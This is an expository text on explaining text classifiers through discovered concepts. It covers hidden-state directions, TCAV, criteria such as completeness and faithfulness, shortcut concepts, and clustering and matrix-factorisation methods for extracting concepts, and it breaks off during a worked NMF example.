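# Explaining Text Classifiers Through Discovered Concepts

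## Text classifiers, labels and concepts

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. For example, news stories can be sorted by topic, film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film, and tweets by whether they are offensive. A text classifier is a program that does the sorting, and the category it assigns to a text is the text's label. Many classifiers are language models, which are neural networks trained first on large amounts of ordinary writing and then on a smaller set of labeled texts. They compute a label through thousands of intermediate numbers that mean very little to a person inspecting them.

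Concept-based explanation tries to describe those numbers in terms that people use. A concept is a notion such as "corporate takeover" or "sarcasm", and explaining a label means saying which concepts the classifier detected in the text and how much they mattered. The label alone does not show this, because different concepts can lead to the same decision, as Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. In a classifier that sorts news by topic, they found one concept for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam, either of which could lead to the label "Sci/Tech". Their method found both without being given them in advance, an approach called concept discovery.

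### From a sentence to a label

A standard design comes from *BERT* (2018), which introduced the Google language model of that name. BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes little more than the token's identity and position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers in a story about rivers than in one about loans. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, and it has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger.

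A label belongs to the whole text, so the classifier needs one vector for the whole text. BERT takes it from an extra token at the front of every input, written CLS for "classification". The final hidden state of this token goes into an output layer that has one weight vector per label. To score a label, the layer multiplies the hidden state and the label's weight vector number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. With four news topics as labels and 768 numbers per vector, the output layer has only 3,072 weights.

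BERT is trained in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, it learns mainly by predicting missing words. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the chosen tokens well from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning adds the output layer and adjusts every parameter in the network on labelled texts. According to *BERT*, the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. Any concepts found in it after fine-tuning therefore depend partly on the labels.

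Language models that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT and Llama families, summarise the text in the last token rather than the first, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Le Bail and colleagues give these models a news story, here one about Andy Roddick and Serena Williams at the U.S. Open, followed by a numbered list of the four topics. The model continues with a single digit, 1 for "Sports", and they analyse the hidden state of the token just before the digit. For the two largest models in their study, they keep the weights fixed and instead learn a few extra input vectors that steer the model towards the task.

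In both designs, the label depends only on the final state of the CLS token. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) describes this token as having to carry all the information that the classifier needs from the text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that it discards useful information still present in other tokens and in earlier layers. Relying on one vector is therefore a drawback for accuracy, but it makes explanation easier because a search for concepts can be confined to that vector. A search at an earlier layer can't be confined to the CLS state, because the remaining layers can still bring in information from the other tokens.

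### The datasets

Five labelled text datasets recur in this research. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) builds AG News from the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest topics of a corpus of 496,835 articles. IMDB, distributed as Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, consists of strongly positive and strongly negative film reviews. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combines seven tweet classification tasks, of which emotion, offensive language and sentiment matter most here. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collects online biographies whose first sentence names the person's occupation, which the classifier has to predict from the remaining sentences. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a large set of Reddit comments in which three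 or five raters marked the emotions in each comment.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news titles and descriptions | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | 120,000 training, 7,600 test |
| IMDB | film reviews | positive, negative | 25,000 training, 25,000 test |
| TweetEval emotion | tweets | anger, joy, sadness, optimism | 3,257 training, 1,421 test |
| TweetEval offensive | tweets | offensive, non-offensive | 11,916 training, 860 test |
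| TweetEval sentiment | tweets | positive, neutral, negative | 45,389 training, 11,906 test |
| BIOS | biographies without their first sentence | 28 occupations | 258,370 training, 99,335 test |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 27 emotions and neutral | 58,009 in all |

Unlike the others, GoEmotions has labels that nest. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the groupings released with the data to sort the 27 emotions into six broad families, and separately into positive, negative and ambiguous sentiment, keeping neutral apart both times. Someone who trains a classifier on the sentiment labels can therefore compare the concepts found behind "negative" with the finer emotion labels that human raters assigned. The comparison will be weak for rare emotions. Of the 36,308 training comments with exactly one label, 39 express grief and 12,823 are neutral.

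The true label is the annotators' answer, which can be unreliable because annotators often disagree. In GoEmotions, at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. An explanation of a classifier concerns the predicted label, even when that label is wrong.

### A concept as a direction

To look for concepts, researchers cut the classifier in two. In the notation of Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, the classifier f is a composition of two functions:

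f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the text, h is everything the network computes up to a chosen layer, and g is everything after it. The output h(x) is a hidden state, which g turns into scores and a label. The researcher chooses where to split the network. Poché and colleagues split it just before the output layer, so for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, h(x) is the hidden state of the CLS token. Le Bail and colleagues do much the same for BERT-type models, but for left-to-right models they take the hidden state one block of layers before the end. This late in the network, the hidden state already contains most of the information from the sentence that the classifier will use.

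Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define a concept as a function a that takes a hidden state and returns one number, the concept's activation. A positive number means that the concept is active. The definition is broad enough to cover very different methods, but in most of them the function is linear. If h now stands for the hidden state of one particular text, then

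a(h) = v · h

where v is a vector of the same length as h. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the activation measures how far the text lies along it.

As a made-up example, suppose hidden states have three numbers instead of 768, and let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) be the direction for "corporate takeover". A story about a bid for a software company has the hidden state (2, −1, 3), so its activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and the concept is active. The tennis story has the hidden state (−1, 4, 0.5), so its activation is −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the concept is inactive.

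Suppose that the output layer's weights for "Business" are w = (1, 0, 0.5). The first story scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Moving its hidden state one unit along v raises the score by w · v = 1, to 4.5. The direction u = (0, 1, 0) has an activation of 4 in the tennis story, the highest so far, but w · u = 0, so moving along u does not change the "Business" score. How strongly a concept is present does not determine how much it matters to a label, so finding strongly active directions does not by itself identify the reasons for a label.

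The simplest directions are the individual positions in the hidden state, called neurons. Early work tried to match each neuron to a concept, with mixed results, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Le Bail and colleagues cite this as the reason for turning to directions that combine many neurons. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn many such directions, add a constant to v · h and set negative results to zero. None of these methods names the concept that v represents, so a person or another model has to name it.

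### What word attribution leaves out

Attribution methods, an older and more familiar kind of explanation, score each word in the input for its contribution to the label, often by measuring how sensitive the label's score is to small changes in that word's vector. The results are usually shown by highlighting the important words in the sentence. Li and colleagues, following earlier work, describe the limitation of attribution as identifying where a model looks but not what it comprehends.

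Barbieri and colleagues give the sample tweet "Leaving whilst its dark is fun. #not", which is labelled "ironic". Suppose an attribution method highlights "fun" and "#not". The classifier may have detected that the hashtag reverses a pleasant word, or it may have learned only that tweets ending in "#not" tend to carry the label. The highlighting would be the same in both cases, but the two classifiers would behave differently on ironic tweets without hashtags.

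A text can also convey a concept through many words, none of which stands for it alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from their dataset of biographies and retrained their occupation classifiers. For each occupation, they compared the share of women whom a classifier labelled correctly with the same share for men. For their neural network, the gap between the two shares had a correlation of 0.82 with the proportion of women in the occupation when the gendered words were present. Without those words the gaps shrank, but the correlation was still 0.74, so the rest of the text evidently carried cues to gender. This does not prove that the network represented gender as such, and a list of word scores has no entry for gender where a reader could check.

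Attribution also explains one text at a time, so anyone who wants to know what a classifier does in general has to read many highlighted sentences and guess at the pattern. People can be bad at this. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the image. They showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight pixels instead of words, and asked how important the image and the caption had each been. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Words are easier to interpret than pixels, so the result may not hold for text, but readers of highlighted text have to make the same inference, from which part mattered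 to what it stood for.

### TCAV and the need for discovery

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues proposed testing for the concept itself. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a person chooses a concept and collects examples of it, such as photographs of striped things for "striped". For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. TCAV runs the examples and a set of random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of hidden states apart. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them.

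The next step measures whether v matters to a label. For each picture of a zebra, TCAV computes how fast the "zebra" score changes as the hidden state moves a tiny distance along v:

S(x) = ∇g_zebra(h(x)) · v

∇ denotes the gradient, which lists how sensitive the score is to each number in the hidden state. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, "striped" passed this test for zebras, and "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron".

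If the network is split just before a linear output layer, the gradient is the weight vector w for every text. S(x) is then always w · v, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score becomes informative only at earlier layers, where the gradient varies from text to text.

The larger restriction is that TCAV scores only concepts that a person has thought of and collected examples for. It revealed the link between "female" and "apron" because somebody suspected that gender might matter and had pictures to test it with. For text, someone would have to gather sentences about takeovers, sentences with sarcasm, and so on for every concept that might explain a label. Poché and colleagues note that labelled concepts are hard to come by and that building datasets for them often introduces human bias. Kim and colleagues, who worked only with images, listed identifying concepts automatically as future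 work.

Methods differ in how they approach that task. Supervised methods start from concepts that people have defined, while unsupervised methods extract directions from the hidden states and interpret them afterwards. Le Bail and colleagues use "supervised" in a different sense, which can mislead. They call their method supervised because it trains on the classifier's predicted labels, but it is unsupervised with respect to concepts because no one specifies which ones it should find.

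Methods also differ in whether they explain an existing classifier or require one built on concepts. TCAV is post-hoc, meaning it explains a trained classifier without changing it. A concept bottleneck model is built on concepts from the start. It first computes a score for each concept and then derives the label from those scores alone. Kim and colleagues compare the two approaches. A built-in explanation needs no separate method to extract it, but building a new classifier may take considerable resources for someone who already has one that works well. A post-hoc method keeps the existing classifier, but its users must then show that the explanation reflects the classifier's internal workings.

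Unsupervised post-hoc methods nearly close this gap when they can also reconstruct an approximate hidden state from concept activations. Feeding that state into g produces a chain from text to concepts to label, which Poché and colleagues describe as an unsupervised concept bottleneck model. The chain can replace the original classifier only to the extent that the reconstructed state preserves the information g uses.

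## What an explanation must add to the label

Le Bail and colleagues found two concepts, technology corporations and spam, behind a news classifier's "Sci/Tech" label. The label alone isn't enough to tell which of them was responsible for a story's classification. The difference matters for predicting how the classifier will treat a new story, because a report on the takeover of a technology corporation could also go under "Business", whereas a report on spam probably couldn't.

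Le Bail and colleagues looked for 20 concepts for each classifier, on datasets with two to four labels. They matched each concept to the label whose texts activated it most strongly on average, and several concepts on different subjects ended up under the same label. A method trained on the predicted labels could easily have produced just one concept per label. Their evidence that this didn't happen is mostly word clouds, made from the texts that activate each concept most, for one model on two datasets. These show that concepts finer than the labels can turn up, but not how often.

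A label's name can also be a poor guide to what a classifier has learned. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers an investigator who has an undocumented classifier and sees only the labels it returns. The method gathers sentences that get a given label, then rewords each one more and more loosely until the label stops being reliable. It favours sentences that keep the label under rewording and differ widely from one another. On average, 92.24% of the sentences it produced for a label did get that label, and it exposed mismatches between what some labels were supposed to mean and what the classifiers had learned. The method shows the range of sentences that get a label, but because it doesn't examine the classifier's internals, it doesn't show which concepts led the classifier to assign that label.

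### Three questions about one label

Someone who asks "why this label?" may want to know why the model predicted it, why the annotators chose it, or why the text got this label rather than another. These questions can have very different answers. For example, an AG News story reporting that Lithuania beat the United States 94–90 in basketball at the Olympics has the true label "Sports", but Le Bail and colleagues' classifier, a version of the language model Pythia-1B, predicted "World".

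Three concepts were active in the story. Two were associated with "Sports". The third was associated with "World" and responded strongly to the characters "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the classifier had often seen this mark in world news. If so, the model predicted "World" because of the agency mark, even though the story is about basketball and its true label is "Sports". Their analysis traces the concept to the words that activated it, which is weaker evidence than seeing the predicted label change when the concept is removed.

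Answering the annotators' question requires a different kind of study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that starts from texts paired with a target, such as restaurant reviews with their star ratings. A general-purpose model turns each text into a vector without using the ratings. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in these vectors, a regression selects the directions that best predict the ratings, and a language model describes each selected direction in a phrase. Each phrase is a hypothesis about what goes with a high or low rating.

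To judge a hypothesis, Movva and colleagues compare the average target Y in texts that have the concept with the average in texts that lack it:

S = |average Y with the concept − average Y without it|

For news headlines, where the target was clicks, mentions of being surprised, shocked or unprepared had a separation of 0.16 in favour of more clicks. Questions put directly to the reader had a separation of 0.12 in the other direction. Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on what is lost when a phrase stands in for a direction:

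S(phrase) ≥ S(direction) − δ

The quantity δ is small when the phrase is true of nearly the same texts that activate the direction. If a direction separates texts by 0.30 and δ is 0.10, the phrase must separate them by at least 0.20. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and US Congressional speeches, 45 of the 60 hypotheses still predicted the target reliably in new texts, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods.

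None of this explains a classifier. A mention of food poisoning may go with low ratings in the data while a particular classifier ignores it and relies on the words "never again". Replacing the true ratings with a classifier's predicted ratings would bring the method closer, but the directions would still come from another model's vectors. They would show what correlates with the classifier's decisions, which may differ from what the classifier computed. The annotators' reasons can still be worth knowing for their own sake. *Position* (2025), a paper about the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, describes a study that looked for features that predict which chatbot replies human raters prefer and found that raters chose toxic replies surprisingly often.

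Comparing predicted labels with true ones helps separate the two questions. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool that extracts concepts from a BERT classifier of AG News. For each concept, the tool counts the predicted and true labels of the texts that activate it. A user can then rank concepts by how often they occur with a particular error, such as predicting "Business" when the true label is "Sci/Tech". The ranking shows correlation, so the top concept may not have caused the error.

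Five PhD students who tried the tool also ran into the problem of unreliable true labels. Some found concepts with high error rates where the classifier's answer looked reasonable. From the short snippets on the screen, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the true label was wrong.

The remaining question is why the classifier chose this label and not another, and the answer depends on which other label the person has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, gives the example of a picture of a husky. General dog features explain why the picture didn't get a label such as "teapot", but only features such as the fur pattern or blue eyes explain why it got "husky" and not another breed.

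The output layer of a text classifier makes the point exact. Take again the made-up story about a bid for a software company, with the hidden state (2, −1, 3) and the weights (1, 0, 0.5) for "Business". Let the weights for "Sci/Tech" be (0.2, 0, 1.1) and those for "Sports" (0, 1, 0). The story scores 3.5 for "Business", 3.7 for "Sci/Tech" and −1 for "Sports", so the classifier predicts "Sci/Tech". Moving the hidden state one unit along the "corporate takeover" direction, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), raises both "Business" and "Sci/Tech" by 1 and leaves "Sports" where it was. The takeover helps to explain why the story isn't under "Sports", but it has no bearing on the choice between the two leading labels. For a choice between labels A and B, what counts is

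(w_A − w_B) · v

This value is 0 for "corporate takeover" when A is "Sci/Tech" and B is "Business". It is 0.96 for a "software" direction of (−0.6, 0, 0.8), so software is a reason for "Sci/Tech" over "Business".

### Concepts that copy the labels

Suppose an explanation of an AG News classifier has four concepts, named "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech". Each concept has an activation of 1 in every text to which the classifier gives the label of the same name, and 0 in every other text. To turn the activations back into a hidden state, the explanation uses the average hidden state of all texts with that predicted label.

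Researchers usually check first whether a set of concepts is complete, meaning that the concepts together are enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions. They replace each hidden state with its reconstruction and count how often the predicted label stays the same. With the four copies, the label always stays the same, provided that the hidden state goes straight into a linear output layer. If "Business" has the highest score for each of a thousand hidden states, it also has the highest score for their average, because each label's score for the average state is the average of its scores for the individual states.

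The copies also have a lot of influence, measured by how much the prediction changes when one concept's activation is set to zero. Setting "Business" to zero for a business story leaves a hidden state of all zeros, so every label scores 0 and gets a probability of 25%, however confident the classifier was before.

Coherence, the similarity in meaning of the texts that activate a concept, comes closest to detecting the problem. Sports stories resemble one another more than they resemble a random mix of news, so a concept that copies the label "sports" scores reasonably well. A narrower concept such as tennis would score higher, but no fixed level of similarity marks the point at which a concept is too broad to be useful.

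A reader of this explanation learns that the classifier predicted "Business" because the story was "Business". The explanation treats every business story alike. An explanation must also distinguish between texts with the same predicted label, so different concepts should be active in different texts. The label copies fail this condition because each one is active in 100% of the texts with its own label and 0% of the rest.

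The concepts in an explanation must influence the prediction as well as distinguish one case from another. A concept for stories that mention Tuesday would also divide the business stories, but it would probably not affect any decision.

The condition also has an exception. A classifier might label a tweet "ironic" exactly when it ends in "#not". The concept "ends in #not" would be active in every tweet with that predicted label and in no others, just like a copy of the label. Yet it would be a complete and very useful explanation, because its name lets a reader work out the label of a new tweet without running the classifier. Since the concept and the copy have identical activations, only their names show which one is informative.

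Some methods produce explanations that repeat the label. On restaurant reviews, one of the rivals to HypotheSAEs that Movva and colleagues tested produced hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which amounts to saying that the rating is low. The rival method's 20 hypotheses together accounted for 78% of the variation in ratings, against 76% for HypotheSAEs. The hypotheses from HypotheSAEs would therefore rank second on predictive power alone, although they mentioned problems a restaurant owner could act on, such as food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

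Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, met the same problem in explanations written as sentences. To the question where mushrooms stay fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", an empty explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Two existing measures scored such sentences highly because they reward any explanation from which a model can predict the answer. Chen and colleagues instead train two models to predict the answer, one from the empty sentence b alone and one from b together with the real explanation r. The score is

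log p(answer | r, b) − log p(answer | b)

An explanation that only restates the answer adds nothing to b and scores about 0. The equivalent for concepts is to ask what a reader who already knows the label can learn from the activations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which concepts that only named the predicted label beat every real method under some conditions, so the same worry applies to concepts.

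### When the finer notion is a bad reason

A concept that distinguishes cases within a label may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a good reason for it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, looked for shortcuts based on concepts instead of single words. They used four sets of reviews (films, shoes, and two of restaurants and other businesses) and a set of yes/no questions. For each set they chose two or three common concepts that should not decide the label, such as music in film reviews.

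ChatGPT marked which texts contained each concept. On restaurant reviews where people had already marked mentions of service, it matched their answer 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilBERT on each dataset and compared its accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for each true label. For positive and negative reviews, their measure of bias is

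bias = (accuracy with c − accuracy without c, positive reviews) − (accuracy with c − accuracy without c, negative reviews)

where c is the concept. A value near 0 means that the concept doesn't push the classifier towards either label. In the film reviews, acting had a bias of 3.70 percentage points and music had 12.07. For shoes, where customers gave one of five ratings and the measure averages over pairs of ratings, style had 11.56. Both music and style occurred mostly in positive reviews in the training data.

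Overall accuracy can hide a bias of this size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier correctly labels 96% of positive reviews that mention music and 92% of those that don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 82% with music and 90% without. Accuracy is therefore 4 points higher with music for positive reviews and 8 points lower for negative ones, which gives a bias of 4 − (−8) = 12 points. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, overall accuracy is 89% with music and 91% without, a gap of 2 points. The real accuracy gap for music was also under 3 points.

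A second experiment suggests that the difficulty of the reviews is not a general explanation for lower accuracy, although negative reviews that mention music may be harder to classify, perhaps because they often praise the soundtrack of a bad film. Zhou and colleagues retrained the classifier on data filtered so that texts with a given concept were all positive or all negative. In one set of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews among those that mention food moved the bias for food from −0.71 to 14.94 and lowered accuracy on reviews that mention food from 74.12% to 58.14%. The test reviews hadn't become harder, so the change came from training.

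Average accuracy across the concepts fell from 79.38% to 74.31% on texts with the concept, but only from 78.08% to 76.56% on texts without it. Music was an exception. Its bias dropped from 12.07 to 8.25 after the filtering, so the objection may hold for part of the original bias.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Masking the ten words most closely associated with music reduced the bias for music only to 8.28. Adding artificial reviews, which ChatGPT made by inserting the concept into texts with the rarer label, reduced it to 4.05. Across eight concepts, the artificial reviews cut the average size of the bias from 4.90 to 2.74. This shows that a short list of suspicious words would have missed much of the problem, though, as with the biographies without gendered words, it doesn't prove that the classifier represents music as a single notion.

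An accurate explanation of this film classifier would have to list music among the reasons for "positive", even though music is a poor reason. If a method kept only sensible concepts, such as praise for the plot, its explanation would look better but hide the classifier's reliance on music.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. In one example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the program never used. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case.

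In their view, people's opinions of an explanation can't establish that it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out using true labels as a test, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. The agency mark in the basketball story is a bad reason to call the story world news, but an explanation that cites it could still be an accurate account of what the classifier did.

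Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as proof of its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

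Faithfulness is difficult to test directly because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Completeness is evidence of faithfulness only as far as this assumption holds. The four copied labels show that it can fail badly, since they match every prediction but contain no reasoning. Influence provides a different kind of evidence because testing it involves interfering with the model, but the copied labels pass that test too.

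Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so a critic can always find inputs for which it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of text. For example, a set of concepts might explain a classifier's predictions well for clear film reviews but badly for sarcastic ones.

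A concept's plausibility comes mainly from its name. A direction called "technology corporations" sounds like a good reason for "Sci/Tech" even if something else in the same stories activates it. Le Bail and colleagues therefore ask for precision (texts that activate the concept contain the named notion) and recall (texts that contain the notion activate the concept). The table adds these to the other criteria, along with simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the classifier's output on new texts.

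| Criterion | What a good set of concepts achieves | Result for concepts that copy the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The concepts together reproduce the predicted labels | Pass |
| Influence | Removing an active concept changes the prediction | Pass |
| Coherence | Texts that activate the same concept have similar meanings | Mostly pass |
| Precision and recall of the name | The concept is active where the named notion is present, and only there | Pass, except where the classifier errs |
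| Distinction within a label | Texts with the same predicted label activate different influential concepts | Fail |
| Simulatability | People or models given the explanation predict the classifier's output better | Fail if they know the label names; may pass if they don't |

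## Extracting concepts by clustering, factorisation and trained concept vectors

An extraction method runs a collection of texts through a trained classifier, records the hidden states and looks for structure that a person could name. Clustering sorts the hidden states into groups, while factorisation describes each hidden state as a mixture of a few shared directions. Other methods train the directions, using the classifier's output as a guide.

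### Choices before the search

The choice of layer affects the kind of concepts a method finds. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) compared four layers of BERT. Concepts from the later layers were more coherent, but most corresponded to only one label each. Concepts from the early layers occurred across labels, and some were purely grammatical, such as a group of nouns. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start at the layer nearest the prediction and move back until the user is satisfied with the concepts. This is practical, but it lets the user pick a layer because its concepts look plausible.

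The researcher also has to decide which pieces of text get a vector. Le Bail and colleagues use one hidden state per text, so their concepts describe whole texts. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, use one per word, and Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, use the hidden states of both words and CLS tokens. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, choose between whole texts, sentences and clauses. They reject pieces of one or two words because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything.

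Researchers have no agreed way to set the number of concepts. Zhao and colleagues tried between 3 and 100. More concepts usually gave better coherence and a higher recovery accuracy (the share of predicted labels that stay the same after reconstruction). Removing a concept usually changed the predictions most when there were about as many concepts as labels, but in that case the concepts may just be copies of the labels.

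A separate search for concepts under each label uses only texts with that label. It can pick out differences among those texts, but it can also return a concept they all share. A single search across all labels can reveal concepts that the labels share. In a test on animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues found a grass concept that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

Finally, the search can use the classifier's predictions or ignore them. If it ignores them, it may return prominent features of the hidden states that have no effect on the label.

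| Method | What gets a vector | Number of concepts | Scope | Use of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | word in context | 1,000 | no labels involved | none |
| Yu and colleagues (LACOAT) | word in context, CLS token | 400 or 600 | all labels together | to pick the relevant words afterwards |
| Jourdan and colleagues (COCKATIEL) | whole text or sentence | 10 or 20 | one set per predicted label | to select texts and rank concepts |
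| Yeh and colleagues | ten consecutive words | 4 | all labels together | during training |
| Zhao and colleagues (HI-Concept) | CLS token | 10 | all labels together | during training |

### Clustering

Dalvi and colleagues searched for concepts in pre-trained BERT, before any fine-tuning on labels. From 250,000 news sentences they dropped function words, words that occurred once, and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. Each occurrence has its own hidden state, so the same word can belong to different groups depending on its context.

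Their method, agglomerative hierarchical clustering, begins with every occurrence in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. Ward's criterion chooses the pair whose merger adds least to the spread of the vectors within groups. For groups A and B with n_A and n_B members and average vectors m_A and m_B, the added spread is

cost(A, B) = n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. Merging two single words at a squared distance of 4 costs 2. Merging two groups of ten words whose averages are equally far apart costs 20, so large groups merge only when they are close together. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 groups, a number they set by trial because two standard rules for choosing it proved unreliable. The procedure needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, which is why they had to thin out the words.

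Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. One group contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the group next to it contained decimals used for sums of money. Another contained "Moms" and "Granny" along with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", even where the sentence gave no hint of anyone's sex. Only about 30% of the 1,000 groups matched a single part of speech, so a search restricted to standard grammatical categories would have missed most of them. This version of BERT assigns no labels, so the study can't show that any of the groups would affect a classification.

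Yu and colleagues apply the same clustering to classifiers in Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT). They cluster the words and CLS tokens of the training texts. To explain a new prediction, they score each token with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradient of the label's score along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. They keep the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half the total attribution. A simple classifier then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster, and ChatGPT, which is given neither the predicted nor the true label, describes what the new text has in common with the cluster.

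At the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the highest-scoring token is CLS, so the explanation is a group of similar reviews. In 95% of the groups for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, at least 90% of the members came from reviews with the same label. With 400 groups, the method can still divide the positive reviews finely, but it often puts a text in the wrong group. For BERT's last layer, the first choice of group was correct for 68.24% of the test vectors, and the correct group was among the first five choices for 94.24%.

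Yu and colleagues also subtracted the average vector of the chosen group from the CLS state. This changed 43.98% of RoBERTa's sentiment predictions, whereas subtracting random vectors of the same length changed 0.14%. The groups therefore contain information that the classifier uses. But the average of a group of positive reviews includes whatever all positive reviews have in common, so the experiment may have removed only positive sentiment in general. Subtracting the average of a different positive group would be a better control for testing whether the classifier uses the group's more specific concept.

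Four annotators rated the explanations of 50 predictions. The groups helped them to understand 44 of the predictions, and ChatGPT's descriptions helped with 17.

### From groups to mixtures

Clustering of this kind puts each vector in exactly one group, although a film review can complain about both the plot and the acting. Factorisation allows for such mixtures. Put the hidden states of n texts into a matrix A, with one row per text and one column per position in the hidden state. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

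A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one text contains. The ᵀ means that W's columns become rows for the multiplication.

Different methods put different restrictions on these matrices. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average hidden state and finds the direction along which the texts vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent, so that knowing one activation gives no information about another. When Poché and colleagues tested explanations by how well they helped a language model predict a classifier's output, ICA did better than PCA. They argue that PCA concentrates the information from all the texts in as few directions as possible, whereas useful explanations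 have many concepts, with only a few active in any one text.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in A, U and W to be zero or more. Concepts can then only add to one another and never cancel out. Suppose a classifier with three numbers per hidden state predicts "negative" for four invented reviews:

| Review | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| "The plot makes no sense." | (4, 0, 2) |
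| "Every actor is wooden." | (0, 3, 3) |
| "Silly plot, flat acting." | (2, 1, 2) |
| "Weak story, dreadful cast." | (2, 2, 3) |

Two concepts are enough, and the zeros reveal them. The first review has 0 in the second position, and nothing can cancel out a positive number, so any concept active in that review must also have 0 there. By the same reasoning, any concept active in the second review must have 0 in the first position. No concept can be active in both reviews, because it would have 0 in both positions and the one remaining concept couldn't supply the missing 4 and 3. Each of the two reviews therefore contains a single concept. The first concept is proportional to (4, 0, 2) and the second to (0, 3, 3), or more simply

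w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1)

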